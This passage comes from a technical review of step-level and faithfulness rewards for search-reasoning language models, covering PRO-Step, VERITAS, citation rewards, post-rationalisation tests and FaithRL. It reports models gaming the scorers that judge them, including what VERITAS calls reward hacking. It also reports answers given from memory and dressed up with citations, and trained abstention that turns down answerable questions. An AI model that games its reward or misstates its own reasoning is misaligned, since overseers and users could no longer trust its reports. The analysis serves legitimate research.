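Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found a related problem in math. They trained a critic model to judge and comment on answers, and rewarded it according to the answer another model gave after reading the comment. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious and left many errors uncorrected. When the reward favoured turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic fixed more errors but also spoiled more correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic for accurate verdicts,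 then adding a reward for successful revisions.

ReARTeR avoids part of this problem because a separate PRM selects which steps need a comment. But the explanation model then has to criticize every step it receives, including sound ones that the PRM scored too low.

Other results are more favourable to this kind of training. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) also rewards critiques based on the revisions they lead to, and reports improvements in both critiques and revisions on five tasks. *RefCritic* (2025) found the opposite gap to the one Xi and colleagues found. Critics trained on example critiques judged solutions accurately but hardly improved them, because their feedback located errors without giving specific advice on fixing them. Explanations therefore need separate tests for truth and usefulness, and ReARTeR's experiments measured only usefulness.

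Sun and colleagues print only one comment from their trained model, and it is not reassuring. It concerns two princes of Anhalt-Zerbst, John IV and John V, and its most useful point is that the policy gave a date of death for the wrong one. But it also approves a sub-question asking who John V's father was, then criticises a follow-up that asks the same thing, calling it "not directly related to the original question". Its suggestions, such as improving the retrieval and verifying the answer, would fit almost any failed step. The paper prints neither the trajectory nor the scores, so readers can't check the comment's other claims or see whether the revision worked.

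If the revision did work, the training rule would count the entire comment as good, including the contradiction, even if only one remark in it was useful. Outcome rewards have the same weakness, because a right answer earns credit for the whole trajectory, including B's confusion of producer and director.

Checking comments directly would not take much work. For *R3* (2025), a general-purpose reward model, five annotators rated a sample of 93 written explanations from the training data. The explanations averaged 2.9 out of 3 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. Sun and colleagues report no such ratings. Kim and colleagues audited the labels behind PRO-Step's PRM but not the reasons that accompany them, and even the labels showed little agreement on pure reasoning steps.

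### When explanations leak into the reasoning

The PRM's written reasons did harm when Kim and colleagues used them to rewrite failed trajectories for PRO-Step's training data. For 1,456 questions that the policy had answered wrongly, they rewrote each attempt from its last sound step. The PRM scored the new trajectories, and the usual filter selected preference pairs by the quality of their final answers. The training set grew from 15,877 pairs to 20,567.

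| Measure | Original pairs | With regenerated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Preferred step favoured in training | 81% | 91% |
| Average EM | 34.5 | 23.8 |
| Average F1 | 44.1 | 34.3 |

Accuracy fell on every test set, with EM on MuSiQue dropping by almost half, from 12.5% to 6.7%. The new thoughts were full of remarks about the criticism, such as why the previous step had been flawed, and Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to these remarks. The remarks could have made the preferred steps easy to recognise by their style, which would explain the better training statistics. The diagnosis is plausible, but they didn't test it, for instance by removing the remarks and retraining.

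The remarks would also puzzle a reader, because they respond to criticism that isn't in the trajectory. Neither safeguard dealt with this, because the filter checked only answers and PRO-Step's criteria for a good step don't include legibility. A developer who wants readable reasoning would have to score legibility separately.

ReARTeR also trains its policy partly on revised steps, and its accuracy rose over three rounds of training. The difference may be because ReARTeR's policy can still receive comments when it answers questions, so training on text written in response to comments better matches how the policy is used.

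### Studies with human readers

Training for accuracy could make reasoning more legible if the text that helps a model most were also the text that people find clearest. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, found evidence against this. They used questions about which events in a person's life overlapped, with all the necessary facts in the prompt. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on correct answers accompanied by one of four kinds of written reasoning:

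- the full reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model;
- a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini;
- an explanation of it, also by GPT-4o-mini;
- a short text, assembled by a program, that names the relation in time and quotes the relevant fact.

For three of the four models, R1's full reasoning led to the most accurate answers. The program's short texts did worse than the summaries and explanations.

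Bhambri and colleagues then recruited 100 people and divided them into four groups of 25. Each group read five examples of one kind and rated them from 1 to 5.

| Rating | R1's full reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Program's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
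| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but they are probably means, since the median of whole-number ratings couldn't be 3.46. Either way, the text that trained models best was the hardest to read. A shorter paper on the same study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), recommends writing separate explanations for users instead of expecting the model's reasoning text to both improve performance and be easy to understand.

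That is sensible advice, but the study provides little evidence about step rewards because its models learned by imitation, without searching or receiving rewards. R1's reasoning was also far more verbose than the other texts, and length alone could explain much of the difference in ratings. Step rewards might even shorten the text, since PRO-Step labels restating and repeating as bad. Repetition is also one of readers' main complaints.

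In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. The users described the reasoning as too long, repetitive and poorly organised. When a model corrected itself or changed direction, they had trouble connecting its conclusions to its premises. They also lacked ways to check claims without searching for the facts themselves.

Chen and colleagues built an interface called ReasonDiag in response. It checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from its premises. It flags suspect steps, shows the evidence, and draws the connections between steps so a user can trace how an error spreads. In interviews, 16 participants said it helped them understand the reasoning and locate the causes of errors. This is the best support for the idea that step-level verdicts with reasons can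 help people, although the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the verdicts and how much from the diagrams.

A clearer layout can help too. *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) compared two interactive visualisations of a model's reasoning with the raw text in a controlled study. With either visualisation, readers understood the reasoning more accurately and felt it took less effort. Both interfaces work on text that a model has already written, so they could improve legibility without changing its training.

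Readers can also follow a text easily and still misjudge how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from two models' reasoning on simple math problems and recorded which later sentences changed. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test was hard, because the influential sentence was sometimes filler such as "let me break this down step by step". Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high legibility rating as proof that readers have understood the model.

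*PatternBloom* (Ge and Huang, 2026) comes closest to testing step-scored search. Its system earns rewards for gathering compact, informative evidence and for following a reasoning pattern that worked on similar questions. Three annotators rated its trajectories on 30 questions alongside those of three systems trained on answer-level rewards. On a scale from 1 to 5, PatternBloom averaged 4.65 for logical coherence and 4.55 for completeness, compared with 3.95 and 3.80 for R1-Searcher, one of the other systems.

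These ratings don't establish that PatternBloom is more legible. The annotators were told to ignore style and phrasing, and nobody tested whether they understood the trajectories. They also saw the reference answers, which could have favoured the more accurate system. PatternBloom's rewards apply to whole trajectories, so even a clear improvement in legibility would not show what scoring individual steps contributes.

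No published study appears to have tested human readers on reasoning from search models trained with step rewards. This is consistent with *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), which reports that researchers judge such systems mainly by their final answers.

PRO-Step would suit a first test because Kim and colleagues trained versions with and without the PRM from the same search trees. Readers could try to find the first unsound step, within a time limit, in trajectories from both versions, matched for length and for whether the answer is right. Some readers would see only the text, some would also see the PRM's scores, and others would see the scores with written reasons. The test should include wrong scores, because a reader who trusts every score will miss any unsound step that the PRM scores as sound.

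## Whether the written reasoning matches the evidence

Evidence faithfulness means that the written reasoning follows from the retrieved passages and the answer follows from the reasoning. It extends step soundness from single steps to the whole path from passages to answer. Causal faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

A trajectory can have evidence faithfulness without causal faithfulness. Suppose the policy learned in training that the film's director is Norwegian. It still searches, finds the right pages, summarises them accurately and answers "Norway". The passages support every claim, but the policy would have given the same answer whatever they contained. A reader can't detect this from the trajectory alone, but could test for it by changing the birthplace on the page to Denmark and checking whether the answer changes.

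### An early experiment in mathematics

Before the current search systems existed, researchers already knew that training on answers can leave faulty reasoning in place. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems in two ways. Under process supervision, the model imitated complete solutions written by people. Under outcome supervision, it generated 96 solutions to each problem, learned from those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle.

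The two models were almost equally accurate: the process-supervised model gave wrong answers on 22.3% of problems and the outcome-supervised model on 23.5%. Human raters checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model. They found at least one wrong step in 11.4% of the process-supervised model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-supervised model's. In one of the flawed solutions, the model calculated correctly that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

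The raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters marked it, the rates are 4.8% and 7.9%, and if one rater is enough, they are 18.0% and 31.7%. The second rate is higher either way, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The two models also differed in more than their feedback, since one copied human solutions and the other learned from its own. Uesato and colleagues ran a cleaner test by adding outcome training to the model that had imitated people. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while flawed reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%. The change in flawed reasoning is well within the noise, so outcome training didn't clearly damage good reasoning in this test, but it didn't improve it either.

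The experiment also produced a result in favour of outcome labels. A reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the outcome labels on only 77%. Training a policy against this reward model, instead of directly on correct answers, cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to check steps because recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. The Qwen team later got poor results from scorers trained on rollout labels, which suggests that the finding doesn't hold throughout mathematics either. In search, a policy can guess or remember a country, so there is even less reason to expect outcome labels to teach a scorer to check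 evidence.

### Three links in a search trajectory

*Beyond Correctness* measures evidence faithfulness in search by checking three points where a trajectory passes from one kind of text to another. It uses an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. The last column gives the share of HotpotQA cases in which Search-R1 passed each check.

| Link | What should hold | Check | Search-R1 |
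|---|---|---|---|
| Thought to query | The query follows from the thought before it | Claude | 82% |
| | | Entailment model | 77% |
| Passage to thought | The next thought uses what the search returned | Claude | 56% |
| Thought to answer | The last thought supports the answer | The answer's words appear in it | 77% |
| | | Entailment model | 46% |

Claude judged the connection between the retrieved passage and the thought that follows it to be the weakest. In one example, the question is what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The retriever returns a biography of a banker that names his parents, Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The policy then writes that it found no information about her husband.

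The result for the link from thought to answer depends heavily on which check is used. The researchers prefer the word match because the entailment model often rejected short answers that the reasoning did support. But the word match is easy to pass. Trajectory B's answer passes because its last thought mentions Norway, even though B found the wrong person's birthplace.

Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the reasoning matched the evidence. DeSA, another system trained on outcomes, had an EM of 42.4% on HotpotQA, close to Search-R1's 43.3%, but its thoughts used the retrieved passages in only 16% of cases. A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting was slightly more accurate than the original over seven test sets, yet its average score for passage-to-thought faithfulness was 36.3%, against 60.8% for the original. When the researchers read the trajectories of the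 version with the formatting reward, they found that it often issued another query without discussing the passages it had just retrieved. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer, so its last thought supported the answer only 15.0% of the time.

These low scores mainly show that the text left out the reasoning. The policy could hardly have matched Search-R1's accuracy without using the passages, which were in its input and could affect the answer without being discussed. But the omission still matters to readers, because nothing in the text connects the evidence to the answer.

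### How VERITAS rewards faithfulness

VERITAS, the training method that the same team built on these measurements, adds two faithfulness scores to Search-R1's reward:

$$R = \text{EM} + 0.05\,F_{\text{passage→thought}} + 0.02\,F_{\text{thought→answer}}$$

The link from thought to query gets no reward because it was already strong. The two faithfulness weights are small, so faithfulness can add at most 0.07 to the reward, and a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one. Raising either weight above 0.05 made the system perform worse.

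Calling Claude for every thought during training would have been too slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a cheaper scorer to reproduce its judgments of whether a thought matched the retrieved passage. An earlier Claude model, 3.7 Sonnet, labelled 27,000 examples from Search-R1's trajectories. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 24,000 of them and agreed with Claude on 89.9% of the rest. One author also labelled 100 examples by hand. The small scorer matched 91 of these labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 85, but this difference is too small to be good evidence of which is better.

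The paper defines a faithful thought as a valid summary of the new information or a valid deduction from it. The judge's prompt requires only that the thought "considers the retrieved information", which is a lower standard. B's first thought discusses the film's page but confuses the producer with the director. A judge that followed the prompt literally would pass it, and B would receive the full 1.07, the same as A. The reward is therefore better suited to catching thoughts that ignore the evidence than thoughts that misread it.

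Timing mattered as much as the reward itself. The main version trains on answers alone for one epoch (a full pass through the training questions), then gradually raises the faithfulness weights over the next half epoch. The table shows averages over seven test sets.

| Training | EM | Passage to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| With a format reward | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
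| VERITAS, passage-to-thought reward | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| VERITAS, thought-to-answer reward | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| VERITAS, both rewards | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |
| Passage-to-thought reward from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% | – |

Rewarding the link from passage to thought improved both that link and the link from thought to answer, and gave the highest accuracy. Adding a reward for the thought-to-answer link brought almost no further benefit. The accuracy gain of 1.6 points is small, but three more training runs of the best version gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the gain probably isn't due to chance in a single run. The researchers did not repeat the baseline in the same way.

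The faithfulness gain is less certain, because the scorer that supplied the reward also produced the passage-to-thought scores after training. A policy that had learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes would also score higher. *Beyond Correctness* argues that its evaluation avoids this circularity by using a different Claude model as the judge, but that applies to its measurements of existing systems, not to the scores for VERITAS. The gain was also uneven, with the score rising from 76.2% to 93.3% on Natural Questions, one of the two training sets, but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

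Rewarding faithfulness from the start raised the faithfulness score to 76.6% but lowered EM to 43.3%. The paper calls this reward hacking and reports that the policy explored less. The evidence for this is thin. An EM of 43.3% is no lower than Search-R1's, and more than half of the EM gap between the early and delayed versions comes from Bamboogle, where they differ by seven questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the early version was slightly more accurate than the delayed one and scored 59.5% for faithfulness, 24 points higher. The paper doesn't report checking the faithfulness scores with an independent judge. If such a judge confirmed them, a developer who cared about checkable reasoning might well prefer the early version, but if the judge disagreed, the paper would be right to call it hacking.

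### Right answers with flawed steps

VERITAS scores each link across all trajectories, whether or not the answer is right. Kim and colleagues instead measured how many right answers came from a flawed-but-correct trajectory, like B. They took 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and had QwQ-32B label the steps without being shown which system had written them. They counted a right answer as flawed if any earlier step was bad. The last column is calculated from the other two.

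| System | Right answers out of 1,500 | Share with a flawed step | Right answers without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-Step | 474 | 26.8% | 347 |
| PRO-Step without its PRM | 447 | 40.3% | 267 |
| Search-R1 | 439 | 33.3% | 293 |
| StepSearch | 457 | 33.0% | 306 |
| ReasonRAG | 430 | 21.6% | 337 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison, because both versions learned from the same search trees. Using the PRM to choose preference pairs raised the number of right answers by only 27 but the number reached without a flawed step by 80, so it improved the reasoning considerably more than the accuracy. The training data help explain this, since the share of preferred examples that were flawed but successful was 19.8% without the PRM and 10.7% with it.

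However, QwQ-32B had also labelled the PRM's training data using the same criteria, so the policy had indirectly learned to satisfy the model that later judged it. Hiding the system's name doesn't remove that advantage. The criteria also count repeated and uninformative steps as bad, so some of these flaws are wasted searches rather than errors of fact or logic. A check by people, or by an unrelated model with a narrower definition of a flaw, would show how much of the 13.5-point improvement comes from reasoning that matches the evidence better.

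ReasonRAG has the lowest flaw rate of all, at 21.6%, which fits poorly with the argument behind PRO-Step. Kim's team maintains that earlier step-scored systems reward luck because they judge each step by the final answer. They reply that ReasonRAG's difference from PRO-Step isn't statistically significant (p = 0.071), that it produced 44 fewer right answers, and that the flaw rate should be read together with accuracy. This is a reasonable defence of PRO-Step, which has slightly more right answers without a flaw. But it doesn't explain why ReasonRAG's flaw rate is about half that of PRO-Step without its PRM, a gap far too large to be chance.

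A likely explanation is that ReasonRAG's labels come partly from a language model's judgement of unfinished trajectories, not from outcomes alone. The policy also learned from steps that GPT-4o wrote. Trajectory length could also matter, because ReasonRAG's labels favour short trajectories and the published rates don't adjust for length. If each intermediate step had a 15% chance of a flaw, 15% of trajectories with one such step would be flawed, but 39% of those with three. ReasonRAG's result is therefore weak evidence that outcome-derived labels are safe, and PRO-Step's version without a PRM remains the better test of them.

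### Rewards for citations

Several groups have begun to reward citations, which give a reader a direct way to check a claim. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, developed a reward for agents that search the open web and end with a written explanation and citations. Before training, a language model breaks each question into simple statements with blanks for the unknown names. The film question would become "the film's director is X" and "X was born in Y", where Y is the answer. After each attempt, a judge model makes three checks:

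1. The final response must name the person, place or thing that fills each blank.
2. The cited pages must support each completed statement.
3. Each supported statement must connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

The citation score $c$ is the share of statements that pass all three. The names don't have to match a reference, so the method catches a wrong name only when the cited pages fail to support it. The connection check prevents the policy from collecting credit for well-supported facts about something irrelevant. The reward for attempt $i$ is

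$$R_i = O_i\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{c_i}{c_{\max}}\right)$$

where $O_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c_{\max}$ is the best citation score in the group.

With citations added to the film example, A passes on both statements and earns 1. B passes on one statement and earns 0.85, because a page supports the producer's birthplace but no page supports the claim about the director. C earns 0. GRPO would then give A an advantage of 0.87 and B 0.53, where the outcome reward alone gave both 0.71. Training would still make B's confusion more probable, but by less than with the outcome reward alone. If the group contained only A and B, B's advantage would be negative. The reward therefore discourages lucky answers most on questions that the policy usually gets right.

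This method improved accuracy more than VERITAS did, though on different tasks. On four sets of hard web-research questions, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 36.6%, compared with 28.7% when trained on answers alone. A 30-billion-parameter agent averaged 43.0%, compared with 37.0%. These tests allowed the agents twice as much input text as training had. With this longer input, training on answers alone left both agents slightly less accurate than before reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this drop to the agents learning a shortcut in which they worked from the last few clues in a question and didn't check the others.

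The effect appears in the citations. The table covers questions that all three versions of the larger agent solved, with an average of 10.1 statements per question.

| Agent | Pages cited | Statements supported | Supported and connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Trained on answers alone | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Trained with the citation reward | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

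Outcome training made the answers less well supported than before, which Uesato's experiment had not clearly shown for mathematics. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a similar shortcut in medicine, where a model rewarded only for its answers retrieves evidence but then ignores it and guesses from memory. The citation reward reversed the decline, but the cited pages still supported only about two thirds of the statements, and only about half of the statements were both supported and connected to the answer. Unlike the count of cited pages, the other two columns depend on a judge, which a manual review of 164 statements found to be right about support in 95.1% of cases.

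Removing the connection check lowered the smaller agent's average from 36.6% to 31.9%, because the agent learned to satisfy isolated statements that had nothing to do with its answer. Giving the citation reward to wrong answers as well lowered the average to 27.1%, below the result of training on answers alone. When nearly every attempt in a group fails, a well-cited wrong answer can score above the group's average, and GRPO then makes that answer more likely.

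*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a judge to score whether the cited documents contain every link needed to reach the answer. The judge subtracts points for irrelevant documents, since a policy could otherwise cite everything it retrieved. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) bases 60% of its citation reward on accuracy and completeness and 40% on format. Its judge may call a claim "fully supported" when the source supports most of it, so a claim with an unsupported detail can still get that label. *MCite-RL* (2026) applies citation rewards to images. It rewards intermediate steps for keeping the relevant part of the image in view and the final citation for marking that part precisely.

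### Whether a citation shows where the answer came from

A correct citation can still mislead readers about how the model reached its answer. The model may write the answer first and then cite whichever passage looks closest, which is called post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested for this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other teams had trained from it.

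Each model received a question with five passages and had to end every sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four words from one of the model's sentences to the end of a passage that the sentence hadn't cited, and asked the question again. The passage that supported the claim was still there, so a model that cited by meaning should have kept its citation. In one case, the base model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

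The table gives the percentage of sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage. Without the added words, the input would be identical to the original and the model would repeat its first answer, so the added words caused all of these moves.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
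| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On two of the three sets based on Wikipedia, the base model moved about one citation in seven. The rates were much lower on RAGTruth, which uses web pages. Search-R1 and ReSearch did no better than the base model. R-Search did slightly worse on all four sets, although only the three-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. R-Search is the only one of the three that rewards steps along the search path, so rewarding those steps evidently doesn't guarantee better citations.

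The study can't rule out a small improvement, because it could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. It also gave the agents fixed passages and an unfamiliar format, unlike their usual setting. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The agents also differ from the base model in all of their later training, not just in reinforcement learning.

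A moved citation can also be interpreted in more than one way. If the copied words state the claim, the altered passage now contains some support for it, and a model that cites it is arguably following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test can also miss post-rationalisation, because a model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the best-matching passage will keep its original citation and pass. The percentages are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on post-rationalisation. They show that a citation can depend on a few matching words, which is a problem for readers who take it as a record of the model's reasoning.

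### What a step scorer cannot observe

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains why better scoring of the text can't solve this problem. A reward model receives only what the policy wrote, so if one policy works out "Norway" from the passages and another remembers it and writes the same words, both must get the same score. Rewarding such text may therefore improve how the reasoning looks without changing the process behind it. Uesato's team gave a similar warning in 2022, noting that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network and not in the steps it writes.

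Step rewards could even produce more trajectories of this kind. Under PRO-Step's criteria, an answer is bad if no successful search came before it. A policy that has already memorised the director's birthplace can meet these criteria by searching, summarising the page and giving the answer it would have given anyway. The reader gains a useful source to check but loses the clue that the model was relying on memory. Rewarding written reasoning during training can make it less informative about how the model reaches its answers.

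The studies that Pan and colleagues collect test causal faithfulness by changing something or by watching how an answer develops:

- Ley and co-authors cut short or alter the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes.
- Lewis-Lim and co-authors track the model's confidence in its answer as it writes. If it is already sure of "Norway" before the first thought, the reasoning that follows probably didn't produce the answer.
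- Chua and Evans plant a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at an answer, and check whether a model that follows the cue admits to it.

These tests measure different things, so a system that passes one may fail another. According to the survey, Lewis-Lim and co-authors found that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 made the most active use of their written reasoning, which often changed their answers, but their reasoning didn't necessarily reveal more of the real reasons for those answers. The results have also been hard to improve. Ley and co-authors tried worked examples in the prompt, further training and direct changes to the model's internal activity, but each brought only marginal gains that didn't carry over to other test sets.

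The survey suggests that rewards will need information from outside the text. Ferreira and co-authors gave a reward model data on which internal states had influenced the answer, so it could detect explanations that didn't fit. Khan and Bhuyan propose a signal that is easier to obtain and needs no access to the network's internals. During training, the software would plant words from the policy's answer in an uncited passage and penalise the policy if its citation moved. Nobody has yet reported training a search agent this way. In Khan and Bhuyan's test, the planted words always appear at the end of a passage, so a policy could learn to ignore the last few words instead of learning to cite what it used. Planting them in random positions would block that shortcut.

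## What would justify trusting the system

In the title of the ReARTeR paper, Sun and colleagues use "trustworthy" to describe rewards rather than the whole system. They mean step scores that are accurate, come with an explanation, and avoid the biases they found in training labels and early steps. Their main tests measure whether such scores lead to more correct answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the policy, the full system still got about half of the HotpotQA questions and 70% of the MuSiQue questions wrong.

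People who rely on a search system need it to behave well in ways that answer accuracy doesn't measure. The table lists four of these behaviors, using the film question whose correct answer is Norway as the example.

| Property | Example | Effect of a reward for sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right for good reasons | Takes "Norway" from the director's page, not the producer's | Encourages it |
| Declines when evidence is missing | Admits that no page gives the birthplace | Depends on the criteria |
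| Withstands bad documents | Looks for a second source when an altered page gives "Sweden" | Little, and possibly harmful |
| Refuses harmful searches | Won't help a stalker find the director's home address | None |

The labeling criteria matter a great deal when a policy declines to answer. In PRO-Step, Kim and colleagues count an empty or uncertain answer as bad, so a policy that answers that it couldn't find a birthplace gets the same label as one that makes up a country.

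### The argument from step scores to trust

Stuhlmüller and Byun made an early case for supervising reasoning in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). People often have to rely on a conclusion, such as a long-range forecast, before they can know whether it is right, but they can still examine how the system reached it. Stuhlmüller and Byun also warned that a system optimised for a measured outcome may learn to satisfy the measure instead of its purpose.

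They had in mind systems that divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise directly. Current search systems fit that description only in part. Most of them still reward the final answer, and a language model usually judges the steps, so the policy can learn to satisfy the judge. For step rewards to justify trust in such a system, four things need to be true:

1. The scorer tracks soundness.
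2. Training on its scores makes the reasoning sounder and doesn't only improve its appearance.
3. The improvement holds for new questions and new sources.
4. Users can act on it, for example by rejecting more of the wrong answers.

### Whether the scorer tracks soundness

The label audits found good agreement on answers, moderate agreement on searches and very little on pure reasoning. A scorer used in training also has to stay accurate as the policy's writing changes, and the VERITAS paper provides some evidence on this.

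Zhou and colleagues trained their scorer on Search-R1's trajectories. On Natural Questions, the scorer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 88.0% of Search-R1's thoughts. For a version of Search-R1 trained with an added format reward, agreement fell to 73.2%, and Cohen's κ fell from 0.69 to 0.38. The scorer also became too lenient, passing 33.9% of that version's thoughts, while Claude passed 24.1%. On HotpotQA, agreement fell much less, from 84.7% to 81.7%.

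The two policies came from the same base model and training algorithm, so even a modest change in the reward can make a scorer less reliable. Training with VERITAS also changes the reward, but the paper doesn't report how well the scorer agrees with Claude on the resulting policy.

### Training a model to decline

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model declines to answer when evidence is missing. The model is given a question and a set of passages, without searching for them itself, and either answers or writes "I don't know". They trained it on MuSiQue-Full, a version of MuSiQue that already includes unanswerable questions, and tested it on that dataset and on altered versions of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

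The researchers made questions in those two sets unanswerable by removing a passage each one needed. For the film question, they might remove the page with the director's birthplace. They kept the passage for the first hop, since the question often gives away what that passage contains. They then had Qwen2.5-7B try each altered question 32 times and discarded the question if any attempt reached the original answer. This removes faulty test items but also questions whose answers the model remembers, so the test can't show whether the model would decline to give an answer that it knows but can't support.

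The outcome reward depends on how the model performed before training. If it was correct on a share $x_0$ of questions and wrong on a share $y_0$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{for a right answer or a proper refusal} \\ 0 & \text{for declining an answerable question} \\ -x_0 & \text{for a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

Under this reward, guessing on an answerable question can do worse than declining, which is impossible with an ordinary reward of 1 or 0. On MuSiQue-Full, untrained Qwen2.5-7B was correct on 59.2% of test questions and wrong on 16.3%. With those values, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if $0.163p > 0.592(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of being right, so a policy should decline unless it is at least 78% sure. The threshold is higher still if the question might be unanswerable, because declining could then earn a reward.

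The comparison system, trained with GRPO, already received a reward for proper refusals. The new reward does not change GRPO's advantages on unanswerable questions, because every attempt is either a proper refusal or a wrong answer, and GRPO's normalisation turns any two reward values into the same pair of advantages. The new reward changes training only through answerable questions, where the policy learns that declining is better than a wrong guess.

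FaithRL also weights individual steps, which in this system are sentences. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B turns MuSiQue's annotated facts into short statements about, for example, who directed a film and where that person was born. During training, the same model checks each sentence against these statements. Only supported sentences count toward the update when an attempt has a positive advantage, and only unsupported ones count when the advantage is negative.

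This rule solves much of the problem with the three attempts at the film question. Under the outcome reward, attempts A and B each had an advantage of 0.71 and C had −1.41. With FaithRL's weights, A's steps keep 0.71. B's two steps concern the wrong person, so they get 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. C's correct identification of the director also gets 0, so training no longer penalises it, while C's misreading still gets −1.41. However, training penalises a mistake like B's only when the attempt fails.

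### What the step weights added

With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of wrong answers fell from 14.4% under GRPO to 7.3% under FaithRL. The step weights alone lowered it to 12.0%, and the new outcome reward alone lowered it to 8.8%, so most of the improvement doesn't require step scoring.

These totals don't show the change in when the model declines to answer. The next table gives percentages for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, averaged over the three test sets.

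| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 18.7 | 32.0 | 86.3 |
| GRPO | 78.2 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 87.5 |
| GRPO with the new reward | 68.6 | 8.8 | 22.5 | 91.1 |
| GRPO with step weights | 71.3 | 8.4 | 20.4 | 84.3 |
| FaithRL (both) | 70.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 94.1 |

Used alone, the step weights made the policy decline to answer more often when the answer was available and less often when it wasn't. On HotpotQA, wrong answers to unanswerable questions rose from 18.4% to 26.9%. One possible reason is that the weights remove the penalty from every supported sentence that leads up to a bad guess.

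The weights helped more when combined with the new reward, raising accuracy on answerable questions by about two points and proper refusals by three. When Gui and colleagues weakened the weights in stages, the share of correct responses fell from 82.4% to 81.1%, 80.4% and then 79.5%. It was 79.8% with no weighting. This is fairly good evidence of a real effect, although the paper reports neither repeated training runs nor confidence intervals.

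FaithRL's caution led it to decline about one answerable question in five, compared with one in eighteen for GRPO. The paper reports that overall correctness hardly changed, but that figure counts proper refusals as correct and gives answerable and unanswerable questions equal weight. If only one question in ten were unanswerable, the GRPO model would be correct on about 79% of questions and wrong on 16%, while FaithRL would be correct on 73% and wrong on 8%. Many people would accept that tradeoff for medical questions, but perhaps not for film trivia.

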